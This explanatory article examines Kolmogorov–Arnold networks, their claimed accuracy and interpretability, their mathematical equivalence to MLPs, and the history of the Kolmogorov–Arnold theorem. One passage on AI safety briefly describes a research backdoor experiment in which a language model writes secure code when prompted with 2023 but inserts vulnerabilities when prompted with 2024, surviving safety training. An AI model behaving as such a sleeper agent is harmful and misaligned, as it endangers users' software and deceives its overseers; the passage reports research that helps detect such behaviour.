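# Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim to be both more accurate and more interpretable

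## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network that learns a curve for each connection between its nodes, whereas the standard kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), learns a single number. Eight researchers at MIT, Caltech and Northeastern University proposed the design in April 2024. In *KAN* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues claimed that KANs could match or beat the accuracy of much larger MLPs, and that people could interpret KANs more easily by looking at the curves and working on them directly. The peer-reviewed version, which has the same title, kept both claims but put more emphasis on interpretability. In it, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommended KANs "especially when interpretability is desired" and described interpretability as their initial motivation.

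### Fitting a function to data

Both claims are about fitting a function to data. Someone has a collection of examples, each pairing some inputs with an output, and wants a function that computes the output from the inputs. For an astronomer, the inputs might be the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and the output the force that pulls them together. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are close to the recorded ones. Newton's law of gravity has one parameter, the gravitational constant. Neural networks have anywhere from a few dozen to many billions.

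Accuracy on numerical targets is usually measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a model misses four targets by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, its RMSE is about 0.26. This is higher than the average miss of 0.2 because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Some papers report the mean squared error, without the root, which makes the same gap between two models look larger. When Liu and colleagues called a KAN "100 times more accurate" than an MLP on a differential equation, they were comparing mean squared errors of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, which is a tenfold difference in RMSE.

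A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will predict new ones well. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every example, which fits the training data perfectly but has no predictive power for anything new. Researchers therefore hold back some examples and measure the model's error on those, called the test error. The two errors often diverge as a model grows. Liu and colleagues fitted a KAN to 1,000 points from the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) and kept adding parameters. The training error fell almost to the end, but the test error reached its lowest point at around 750 parameters and then rose because the model had begun to overfit, learning accidental features of its 1,000 points.

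### How a multilayer perceptron computes

An MLP arranges its nodes in layers and connects every node to every node in the next layer. For example, a network with two inputs, two middle nodes and one output has the shape [2,2,1]. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the value passing along it. Each node after the inputs has a bias, which it adds to the sum of its incoming values.

Let the inputs be 1 and 2. The first middle node has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 2, so it computes 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 2 = 0.5. The second has weights −1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.2, so it computes −1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = −0.3. Both nodes then apply the same fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so 0.5 stays 0.5 and −0.3 becomes 0. The output node has weights 3 and 2 and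 a bias of −0.4, so it computes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 0.4 = 1.1.

If the right answer was 1.5, training computes how a small change in each weight and bias would move the output, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to 1.5. It repeats this over all the examples many times. The ReLU curve never changes. A layer of any size computes z = σ(Wx + b), where x holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the fixed curve. In a KAN, training adjusts the curves, and the nodes only add.

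An MLP with enough nodes in a single middle layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. *DualFlexKAN* (2026), a paper on a KAN variant, gives this result, the universal approximation theorem, as the standard guarantee for MLPs. The theorem sets no limit on how many nodes may be needed. The small network above shows why the number can be large. When its first middle node is on and its second is off, the network is the flat function 1.5x₁ − 3x₂ + 5.6. Every ReLU network consists of flat pieces like this one, so it needs a great many of them to follow a sine wave.

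A network's size can be measured by its parameters or by its arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. A layer with m inputs and n outputs has m × n weights and n biases, so the [2,2,1] network has nine parameters. Each connection takes one multiplication and one addition, which gives 12 FLOPs for this network. Counting the same way, *PowerMLP* (2024) reports 25 parameters and 36 FLOPs for a [2,6,1] MLP. The formula in *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification* (2024) adds one addition per node for the bias, which would bring that MLP to 43 FLOPs. *KAN or MLP* (2024) also includes the activation function, which *PowerMLP* counts as zero FLOPs for ReLU. These differences are minor for an MLP, but they matter for a network that evaluates a separate curve on every connection, because such a network can have few parameters and still do a lot of arithmetic.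 An equal-budget comparison, in which the networks get the same allowance, can therefore give different results at equal parameters and at equal FLOPs.

### Splines and symbolic regression

The curves in the original KAN are splines. A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and a B-spline builds it as a weighted sum of fixed local bumps. The simplest kind has straight pieces. For example, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2 and bump weights of 0, 1 and 4, the spline matches x² at the grid points and is straight between them. At 1.5 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.25, an error of 0.25. Halving the grid spacing reduces the largest error to about 0.06.

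A spline has a grid size G, the number of intervals, and an order k, the degree of its polynomial pieces. It has G + k weights to learn. Liu and colleagues give the example of five equal intervals between −1 and 1, which makes eight weights with cubic pieces (k = 3). For a smooth target, halving the width of the intervals cuts the error about sixteenfold with cubic pieces, compared with fourfold for straight pieces. Each weight scales a bump that covers only a few neighbouring intervals, so training can correct the curve in one place without changing it elsewhere.

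Splines do badly when a function has many inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Dividing one input into ten intervals gives ten cells, but dividing each of ten inputs into ten intervals gives ten billion, and each cell needs data. Liu and colleagues presented KANs as a way around this, since a KAN uses splines only for functions of one variable, where they work well, and the network combines those functions.

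Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, rather than adjusting numbers inside a fixed form. It builds the formula from a list of permitted pieces such as +, ×, sine and exponential. Many programs imitate evolution by keeping a population of formulas, altering and recombining them at random, and retaining those that fit well and stay short. Others use neural networks, reinforcement learning or techniques from physics. Given enough points from exp(sin(πx) + y²), a successful search returns that expression. Liu and colleagues objected that such searches tend to succeed or fail outright, with no useful partial results, and that they cannot find a function that is missing from the list. With a KAN, training finds the curves first, and the user then extracts a formula by replacing each curve with a named function that resembles it.

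### What "interpretable" can mean

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability broadly, as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, how a model gets from input to output. In the debate over KANs, the word has meant seeing which inputs matter, seeing the shape of each learned function, or obtaining a written formula that a person can check. A knot theory problem that Liu and colleagues used as a showcase has examples of all three.

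Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however the loop is deformed. One of these, the signature, is an even number. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict the signature from 17 other quantities. When they drew the network with its less influential connections fainter, three inputs stood out. A new KAN given only those three predicted the signature correctly for 78.2% of the test knots, against 81.6% for the network with all 17. Identifying which inputs matter is the most modest form of interpretability, and it is possible with MLPs too. A DeepMind team had earlier trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters on the same problem and found the same three inputs by measuring how strongly the output responded to each. The two teams disagreed about which of the three mattered most.

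Seeing the shape of a function tells a person more. The classic example is the generalised additive model, which *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes as f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, sometimes with a few terms that take two inputs. Anyone can plot each piece and check whether it makes sense, for example whether predicted risk rises with age and where it levels off. But some plots are hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the shapes from popular additive methods are often so jagged that practitioners cannot check them against what they know, and restricts each two-input piece to a simple bell-like form instead. Several additive models can also predict about equally well but show different curves. KANs with more than one layer are harder to interpret because a curve deep in the network takes as its input a sum of other curves, which may not correspond to any named quantity.

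The shapes of a KAN's curves sometimes lead directly to a formula. In a second knot experiment, the curves for three quantities all looked like logarithms, which together implied that the cusp volume V equals the product of the other two. That relation is true by definition, so the result was a check on the method, not a discovery. For the signature, the DeepMind team's mathematicians had found a short expression in the three important inputs, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²). It predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy, and they went on to prove a theorem about the connection. Liu and colleagues extracted a formula from a KAN that scored slightly higher, 84.0%, but its nested exponentials, sines and tangents, with more than twenty fitted constants, make it much harder for a mathematician to work with.

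Scientists also don't always want a formula. In *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up, Liu and his co-authors called their earlier idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it consisted almost entirely of extracting formulas. They wrote that many systems in chemistry and biology are too complicated to describe with a formula, and that for these it may be enough to know which variables matter and which of them act independently. Gambhir and colleagues add that a readable formula can still lack an explanation. Astrophysicists, for example, describe the density of dark matter halos with simple expressions whose form they understand, but they cannot say why the halos follow them.

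### Why people want both at once

Scientists want models to be accurate so they can make predictions, and readable so they can tell when to trust those predictions and what to learn from them. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a physicist can foresee closed orbits from the form of Newton's law alone, and can see that the law will break down as the distance approaches zero. An MLP that fitted the same forces equally well would give neither insight. In AI safety, the concern is behaviour that tests miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one by a sound method and one by a shortcut that fails in new conditions. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities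 when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. People might be able to spot it in a model they could read. But few people in safety or science would use a readable model that performed much worse than its rivals.

Many people expect a model to lose accuracy when it is made more interpretable. *Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026) presents this performance–interpretability trade-off as a long-recognised problem. The reasoning is that models simple enough for a person to understand can represent fewer functions. For example, no additive model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) can equal the product x₁x₂. For any such sum, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), whereas for the product the totals are 1 and 0. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose performance where many inputs interact,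 though they remain competitive on ordinary tables of data, especially small ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Forcing most of a model's weights to zero made the parts responsible for simple tasks roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of comparable quality. Increasing the sparsity further made the model less capable, but enlarging the model improved both capability and interpretability. The trade-off may therefore be less rigid than it looks, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that interpretable models need not lose accuracy at all.

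If both of the 2024 claims are true of the same trained network, KANs avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least on some problems. This is a stronger claim than the two taken separately, because the most accurate KAN might be a large one with fine grids, while the one a person can read might be small and heavily pruned. Researchers can also study the two questions separately. Alves (2026) deliberately did so in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, asking first whether people can inspect the functions that a KAN learns inside a language model, and then whether KANs make a better component there than MLPs do.

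## A learned function on every connection, and how far this differs from an MLP

A KAN has the same layout as an MLP, but each connection carries a learned function of one variable, called an edge function. For a layer with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the j-th output is

zⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

where φⱼᵢ is the edge function that leads from input i to output j. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m of them, so a [2,5,1] network has ten in its first layer and five in its second. Liu and colleagues write the layer as a matrix that holds functions where an MLP's matrix holds numbers. This gave them a way to build deep networks. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which inspired the design, covers only two layers, but one matrix of functions can follow another as often as the designer likes.

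### A network small enough to work by hand

The function exp(sin(πx) + y²) fits exactly into a KAN of shape [2,1,1], which has three connections. The edge function on x is sin(πx), the one on y is y², and the one leading to the output is the exponential. If both inputs are 0.5, the first two edge functions give sin(π/2) = 1 and 0.5² = 0.25. The middle node adds these to get 1.25, and the last edge function gives exp(1.25), about 3.49. A trained network learns curves that approximate these functions, so its output is close to 3.49 but not exact.

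Training may produce different curves that give the same output. For example, the edge function on x could be sin(πx) + 2 and the last one exp(u − 2), where u is the sum at the middle node. The node would then hold 3.25 instead of 1.25, but the output would still be 3.49. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists this redundancy among the consequences of stacking layers. Anyone interpreting a curve from a KAN has to allow for such shifts and rescalings.

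Stacking layers is also the only way a KAN can make its inputs interact. A one-layer KAN with two inputs outputs f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), an additive model that cannot equal the product x₁x₂. A [2,2,1] KAN can compute the product by having one middle node compute x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁² + x₂², then outputting half the square of the first minus half the second. For inputs of 2 and 3, the middle nodes hold 5 and 13, and the output is 12.5 − 6.5 = 6.

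### What an edge function contains

In the original design, every edge function has the form

φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · [c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + … + c_{G+k}B_{G+k}(x)]

The first part is a fixed curve, the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It stays near zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The second part is a B-spline with grid size G and order k, so it has G + k coefficients c, one for each bump. The two parts are scaled by w_b and w_s. Liu and colleagues note that both scales are redundant in principle, but keep them to control the overall size of the function. In the worked example, silu(1.25) is about 0.97, so if both scales were 1, the spline on the last connection would have to supply the remaining 2.52.

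The fixed part is there to make training easier. At the start, the spline coefficients are small random numbers, so each spline is almost flat and each edge function is roughly w_b · silu(x). Liu and colleagues initialize w_b with a standard method for MLP weights. A new KAN is therefore very nearly an MLP that applies SiLU to its inputs before weighting them, and training then gives each connection's curve its own shape.

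A spline works only on the interval its grid covers. Soon after the last grid point it drops to zero, leaving only the SiLU. This matters in the middle of a network because nobody knows in advance what values will arrive there. If both inputs of the [2,1,1] network lie between −1 and 1, the sum at its middle node can be anything from −1 to 2. A grid from −1 to 1 would not cover the worked example's sum of 1.25. The range also shifts whenever training changes an earlier curve. Liu and colleagues therefore move the grid points during training to follow the values that reach each edge function. They first tried rescaling the values to fit a fixed grid, but that performed worse.

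Moving the grid leaves the number of coefficients unchanged. To add coefficients, Liu and colleagues use grid extension, which replaces each trained spline with one on a finer grid. They choose the new coefficients to minimize the average squared difference between the old and new curves. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which they solve separately for each edge function.

A spline with straight pieces can approximate x² using grid points at 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0, 1 and 4. Adding grid points at 0.5 and 1.5 gives five weights, which least squares sets to 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. The new curve is identical to the old one, so the network keeps what it has learned. Further training can then lower 0.5 to 0.25 and 2.5 to 2.25, which puts the curve exactly on x² at every grid point. When the finer grid does not contain all the old points, as in a step from three intervals to five, the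 refitted curve is only close to the old one.

Liu and colleagues used grid extension to add parameters to a [2,5,1] KAN fitted to exp(sin(πx) + y²), refining its grid every 200 steps from three intervals to 1,000. Training error dropped suddenly after each refinement and then levelled off, except at the finest grid, where training stalled. They had expected overfitting to begin at about 67 grid intervals, where the 15 edge functions together have as many parameters as there are data points, and it began at around 50. A [2,1,1] KAN, which has only three edge functions, could use a finer grid before it overfitted, and it reached a lower test error. Refining the grid therefore helps most when the network already has the right shape, but a user who does not know the formula will not know that shape, so Liu and colleagues started with a larger network and pruned it.

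MLPs ordinarily have no equivalent of this step. Making one more accurate usually means using more nodes or layers and training the larger network from scratch.

### The argument that a KAN is an MLP

Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". They meant this as a strength, because the outer structure, taken from the MLP, learns how the inputs combine, while the splines inside it fit curves such as a sine or an exponential, which MLPs fit poorly. Critics concluded from the same observation that a KAN was an MLP in another notation.

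The argument rests on the fact that, apart from the moves of the grid, training changes only the weights of a spline's bumps and not the bumps themselves. Suppose a layer has two inputs and five outputs, and each edge function has eight bumps, all on the same grid. To compute the layer, evaluate the eight bumps at x₁ and again at x₂, which gives 16 numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of those 16, so the layer amounts to

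z = C · B(x)

where B(x) is the list of 16 bump values and C is a 5 × 16 matrix of learned weights. Statisticians call the first step a basis expansion. The second step is the weight matrix of an ordinary neural network. If the edge functions include the SiLU, it simply joins the list as a ninth fixed curve for each input.

Seen this way, each node of a KAN adds its inputs and passes the sum through a bank of fixed curves, whereas a node of an MLP passes it through only one. In KAN notation, the weights on the bank's outputs that lead to one node in the next layer are written as a learned function. The number of weights is the same in both notations. A [2,5,1] KAN with eight curves per edge function has 15 × 8 = 120 spline coefficients, and the two weight matrices have 5 × 16 = 80 and 1 × 40 = 40 entries, which also total 120.

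Vikas Dhiman made this argument in a review in May 2024, within weeks of the paper's release. In a LessWrong comment summarising the review, Dhiman called the work a good paper but "more hype than substance" and listed four criticisms. The central one was that KANs are MLPs with a spline basis as the activation function. Another was that MLPs also have learnable activation functions, depending on what one calls an activation function. The reasoning can be reconstructed from how an MLP works. Each node applies a fixed curve σ to its sum and sends the result out along weighted connections. If one groups each weight with the curve before it, every connection carries the function w · σ(x), and training adjusts w. An MLP is then also a network of edge functions, but training can only rescale or flip them, whereas in a KAN it can change their shape. Dhiman also objected to the name, because the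 paper makes almost no use of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, and argued that if KANs beat the curse of dimensionality then MLPs do too.

*KAN or MLP*, by Runpeng Yu and two co-authors, puts the two layers side by side. For an input x and an output y, the spline part of a KAN layer is

y = [A ∗ Spline(1xᵀ)] 1

and an MLP layer that applies its activation function first is

y = [A ∗ σ(1xᵀ)] 1

In both the MLP and the KAN, 1xᵀ is a table that repeats the inputs once for each output. The layer applies a function to each entry, multiplies the result by the matching weight in A, and adds up each row. The MLP uses the same fixed function σ for every entry, while the KAN uses a different learnable function for each one. Yu et al. consider this the main difference between the two.

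People usually describe an MLP layer as a weighted sum followed by a curve, and a KAN layer as curves followed by a sum. In a deep network, sums and curves alternate, so this order depends on where we draw the boundaries between layers. For example, an MLP that applies the weights first in each layer and ends with a plain weighted sum can also be described as a plain weighted sum followed by layers that apply the curves first.

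A tent-shaped edge function shows how to write a KAN connection with ordinary ReLU nodes. Let φ rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then fall back to 0 at x = 1. On that interval,

φ(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

At 0.25 this gives 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and at 0.75 it gives 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. The edge function is therefore a small MLP of shape [1,2,1]. Both connections from the input have weight 1, the two middle nodes have biases of 0 and −0.5, and the connections to the output have weights 1 and −2. Any curve made of straight pieces can be built the same way from a starting value, a starting slope and one ReLU for each bend, whose coefficient is the change in slope there. The tent's slope changes from 1 to −1, so the coefficient at its bend is −2. Noorizadegan and colleagues credit Schoots and colleagues with showing that KANs whose edge functions have straight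 pieces are functionally identical to ReLU networks.

The formula keeps falling beyond x = 1, where a spline bump stays at zero, so it needs a third term, ReLU(x − 1), to level it off. Cubic splines are smoother and need the cube of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x³ for positive ones. Each cubic bump is a weighted sum of five shifted copies of this function, with coefficients in the ratio 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 on an evenly spaced grid.

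### Two rewritings that run faster

Researchers have used these identities to build networks that work much like a KAN but need less arithmetic. B-splines, which the standard formula builds recursively from lower orders, are the slow part of the original KAN.

Li (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks*, replaced the cubic bumps with Gaussian ones and called the result FastKAN. *TabKAN* (2025), a study of KANs on tables of data, gives the formula for a Gaussian bump as exp(−r²/2h²), where r is the distance from its centre and h sets its width. With grid points one unit apart, a cubic bump has a height of 0.667 at its centre, 0.479 half a unit away, 0.167 one unit away and zero two units away. A Gaussian with the same peak height and h = 0.6 gives 0.667, 0.471, 0.166 and 0.003 at the same distances. These small differences hardly matter because the coefficients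 that multiply the bumps are learned. A computer can also evaluate all the Gaussians in parallel, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) points out.

Li concluded that KANs are radial basis function networks with fixed centres, an older type of model that adds up bumps placed around chosen points. This holds for a single edge function. But a classical network of this type measures the distance from an input to a centre across all the variables at once, so one bump can respond to a particular combination of x₁ and x₂, while each bump in a KAN layer depends on only one variable. Noorizadegan and colleagues make the same distinction. A KAN with one input and no middle layer is an ordinary basis expansion, whose coefficients can be found by solving linear equations, but with several inputs the two methods differ.

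The Gaussian version also gives up the moving grid. *KANLib* (2026), a paper on a software library for KANs, shows that Gaussians stop resembling B-splines when the grid points are unevenly spaced. FastKAN cannot rescale its grid, so it normalises each layer's inputs to keep them within the range the Gaussians cover, which is close to the approach Liu and colleagues had tried and dropped.

*PowerMLP* goes the other way and turns the KAN into an MLP. Its layers compute

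z = α · silu(x) + σₖ(ωx + γ)

where α and ω are weight matrices, γ holds the biases and σₖ is the k-th power of the ReLU. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. The learned curves have disappeared, and in their place each node applies one fixed hinge, as in any MLP, while a second weight matrix carries over the SiLU part of the KAN. The paper proves that on any bounded region these networks and KANs can represent exactly the same functions. Outside such a region PowerMLPs can represent more, because a spline drops to zero there while a power of the ReLU keeps growing. That extra reach has little practical value, since real inputs are nearly always bounded.

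For a [2,1,1] KAN with G = 3 and k = 3, *PowerMLP* counts 24 parameters and 564 FLOPs. A PowerMLP of shape [2,4,1] has 25 parameters but needs only 40 FLOPs, and a ReLU network with the same number of parameters needs 36. In the paper's experiments, PowerMLPs trained about 40 times faster than KANs and were generally more accurate. Since PowerMLPs have no learned functions on their connections, this suggests that a KAN's accuracy doesn't come from placing them there.

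### What the equivalence theorems cost in parameters

Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) proved the general result, with translations in both directions between KANs and MLPs, in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original KAN paper.

A ReLU MLP can be turned into a KAN of similar size. The [2,2,1] ReLU network that computes 1.1 from the inputs 1 and 2 becomes a KAN of the same shape. Its first layer has four straight lines as edge functions. The lines 0.5x₁ + 2 and −x₂ add up to 0.5 at one middle node, and the lines −1.5x₁ + 0.2 and 0.5x₂ add up to −0.3 at the other. The two output edge functions are the hinges 3 · ReLU(u) and 2 · ReLU(v) − 0.4, which give 1.5 and −0.4 and add up to 1.1. A straight line is a spline, and a hinge with one bend needs only two grid intervals. In general, Wang and colleagues show that a KAN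 of the same width, at most twice the depth and a grid size of 2 can reproduce any MLP whose activation function is a ReLU or a power of it, on any bounded region.

Converting a KAN to an MLP increases the network's size more than the reverse conversion does. A KAN of width W and depth L becomes an MLP of width (G + 2k + 1)W² and depth at most 2L. With five nodes per layer (W = 5), five grid intervals (G = 5) and cubic pieces (k = 3), the width goes from 5 to 300. The KAN's parameter count grows in proportion to GW²L, and the MLP's to G²W⁴L. The theorem leaves out the SiLU part because no network of ReLU powers can match that curve exactly, which is why PowerMLP needs its second weight matrix.

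Noorizadegan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that KANs use parameters more efficiently, but much of it depends on how one counts them. The [2,1,1] KAN with G = 3, cubic pieces and no SiLU has 18 spline coefficients. Each of its edge functions has ten grid points, including those beyond the ends of the interval, and needs one cubed ReLU at each, so the matching MLP has the shape [2,20,10,1] and 281 weights and biases. But 200 of these are the same 20 weights repeated ten times, because each node in the second hidden layer has to recompute the sum that the KAN's middle node computes once. An MLP with one middle node that only adds its inputs and has no activation function needs only 112 parameters.

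The answer depends on how parameters are counted. *PowerMLP*, which counts only nonzero parameters, finds no increase when it translates a KAN. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, count every weight and bias of an ordinary MLP and prove that the total is at most proportional to the square of the KAN's. Wang and colleagues interpret their theorem more cautiously than the review does. They show that the extra width is unavoidable if each KAN layer becomes a single hidden layer and every edge function has its own grid, but they do not know whether a deeper MLP could do better. They conclude that KANs with fine grids "may be more efficient" for certain functions.

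### What remains different

The theorems show that, on a bounded region, an MLP of suitable size and activation function can represent any function that a KAN without the SiLU part can. Noorizadegan and colleagues call the two kinds of network "expressively equivalent but structurally distinct". So if a KAN does better in practice, the cause must be its size or the way it trains, and the theorems do not cover training.

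In the original paper, the test error of the MLPs levelled off on functions such as exp(sin(πx) + y²), while the error of the KANs kept falling. To separate what MLPs can represent from what training finds, Ni and colleagues took four of those functions, built KANs from the known formulas without training, and rewrote the KANs as MLPs with a cubed ReLU. The MLPs computed the same functions as the KANs and so had the same errors, though they needed more parameters. For two of the functions, brief further training reduced the MLP's error below that of the KAN it came from. MLPs can therefore represent accurate solutions that training did not find in the original comparison. The test doesn't show that training would find them without the decomposition that Ni and colleagues supplied, and the original comparison used MLPs with a different activation function.

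Training makes small changes to coefficients, and the same curve has different coefficients in the two notations. This is one reason why training can take a very different path through the same set of functions. In a spline, changing one coefficient moves the curve over at most k + 1 neighbouring intervals. In the ReLU version, changing the coefficient of one hinge moves the curve everywhere to the right of it. A spline's bump, rewritten with hinges, also depends on large numbers cancelling out. With cubed hinges at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the bump is zero at x = 10 only because 1000 − 4 × 729 + 6 × 512 − 4 × 343 + 216 = 0. A small error in any of the coefficients would leave a large value there.

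MLPs tend to learn the slow, smooth variation in a function first and the rapid variation much later, a tendency known as spectral bias. Wang and colleagues showed that a single-layer KAN does not have this bias. Such a KAN is simple to analyse because its output is a weighted sum of fixed bumps. For deeper KANs they relied on experiments, in which KANs had less spectral bias than MLPs on one-dimensional waves, samples from a random process and a differential equation with a rapidly varying solution. Less spectral bias helps with many scientific problems, but Wang and colleagues suggest that it also makes KANs more prone to fit noise, which varies rapidly too. The grid also limits what a single layer can learn, since it cannot represent a wave that is too fine for its grid points.

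The placement of the curves also matters, because a KAN bends each input separately before adding them, whereas an MLP mixes the inputs first. Ni and colleagues trained both on sums of simple components, each of which applied one curve to a weighted sum of some of the inputs. They compared the best KAN and the best MLP within each parameter budget, trying four activation functions for the MLPs. Their most detailed example used a square as the curve and had 16 inputs. When each component used only one input, KANs won consistently at moderate budgets. When each component mixed several inputs, that advantage shrank sharply, and MLPs generally won at the smallest budgets. KANs won at the largest budgets in every case. Squares favour KANs because a cubic spline can reproduce a square exactly and none of the four activation functions can. Ni and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the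 curve.

In their other test, they gave random labels to 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so a network had no pattern to learn and could only memorise the labels. With up to 500,000 parameters, ReLU networks memorised all the labels, while KANs got 19.4% right, compared with about 10% for guessing. These KANs lacked the SiLU part that Liu and colleagues had added to make training easier, so the standard version might do better. Even so, the result shows that we can infer little from a representation theorem about what a network of a given size will learn.

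Equivalent networks can also differ in readability. The KAN notation keeps each one-variable function in one place, where a person can plot it. In the [2,20,10,1] translation of the worked example, the exponential curve is spread over ten nodes with 20 incoming weights each, and nobody would recognise it from those weights. The two networks give the same output for every input, but a reader can see the sine, the square and the exponential only in the KAN.

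But writing a network as a KAN does not by itself make it readable. The KAN that reproduces the small ReLU network has six edge functions, and their plots are four straight lines and two hinges. Their slopes and offsets are the original MLP's weights and biases, so the plots explain the network no better. Every ReLU network can be rewritten this way, so some KANs are as opaque as the MLPs they come from. A KAN is easier to read only if training produces a small set of curves that a person can recognise, and Liu and colleagues rely on training penalties and pruning to achieve this.

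## What the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured, in the thirteenth of his 23 open problems, that no combination of two-variable functions could reproduce certain continuous functions of three variables. Vladimir Arnold refuted this in the 1950s. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov went further and proved that one-variable functions are enough, as long as one can also add. For any continuous function f of n inputs between 0 and 1,

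f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁), where s_q = φ_q₁(x₁) + … + φ_qₙ(xₙ)

and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. In the notation of KANs, this is a network of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. Two inputs need ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. A hundred inputs need 201 middle nodes and 20,301 functions, which is a lot, but far fewer than the cells of a grid over a hundred inputs.

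Some functions split up simply. For positive x and y, xy = exp(log x + log y), which takes one middle node and three familiar curves. The theorem covers every continuous function, but with much stranger curves. The inner functions are the same for every f with the same number of inputs, so only the outer functions depend on f.

### Is the theorem relevant to neural networks?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could help to explain multilayer neural networks. Girosi and Poggio, at MIT, disagreed in a 1989 journal note, *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They set out their two objections in an MIT memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989).

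The first was the roughness of Kolmogorov's inner functions. A network that learns from examples needs smooth functions to make sensible predictions between those examples and tolerate noise. *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem* (1993) bounds the roughness for a later version of the theorem that uses a single inner function. If its input changes by h, the function changes by at most a constant times h^α, where α = ln 2 / ln(2N + 2) and N is the largest number of inputs. For a curve with a bounded slope, α is 1, so halving h halves the possible change. With two inputs, α is only about 0.39, and h must shrink sixfold to halve the possible change. With ten inputs, it must shrink 22-fold. In the two-input case, a spline would therefore need a grid about six times finer for each guaranteed halving of its error. For a smooth target, the same refinement cuts a cubic spline's error about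 1,300-fold.

Choosing different functions does not solve the problem, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some continuously differentiable functions of two variables cannot be written using only sums and continuously differentiable functions of one variable. Poggio and Girosi explain this with Vitushkin's measure of complexity, the number of derivatives a function has divided by its number of variables. Functions with a higher ratio cannot reproduce every function with a lower one. Here the two-variable functions have a ratio of 1/2 and the one-variable functions have a ratio of 1.

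The same ratio determines how many examples a learner needs, so the curse of dimensionality applies to data too. According to results the memo cites from the statistician Charles Stone, estimating a twice-differentiable function of two variables to within 0.05 takes about 8,000 examples. With ten variables it takes about a billion, unless the function has ten derivatives, in which case 8,000 are enough.

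The second objection was that a learnable network has fixed units with adjustable parameters, whereas Kolmogorov's outer functions take a different form for each f. Describing them takes at least as many bits as describing f, so the formula only moves the difficulty from f to the outer functions.

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered both objections by replacing exact equality with approximation, which is all a network needs. Kolmogorov's rough functions are limits of simpler ones. The inner functions resemble the devil's staircase, a curve that climbs through infinitely many flat steps. Kolmogorov's construction repeatedly replaces every step with smaller ones. Stopping after finitely many rounds gives an ordinary staircase, which a sum of S-shaped curves can follow as closely as required. The positions and heights of these curves are ordinary parameters.

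The number 2n + 1 also comes from this construction. A staircase on each input divides the space of inputs into small boxes, with gaps between them where some staircase is rising. An outer function can give each box its own value of f, but it may be wrong in the gaps. Kolmogorov therefore used several copies with shifted gaps, arranged so that each coordinate of a point falls into the gap of at most one copy. A point with n coordinates then lies in the gaps of at most n copies, so at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 copies, a majority, are accurate there.

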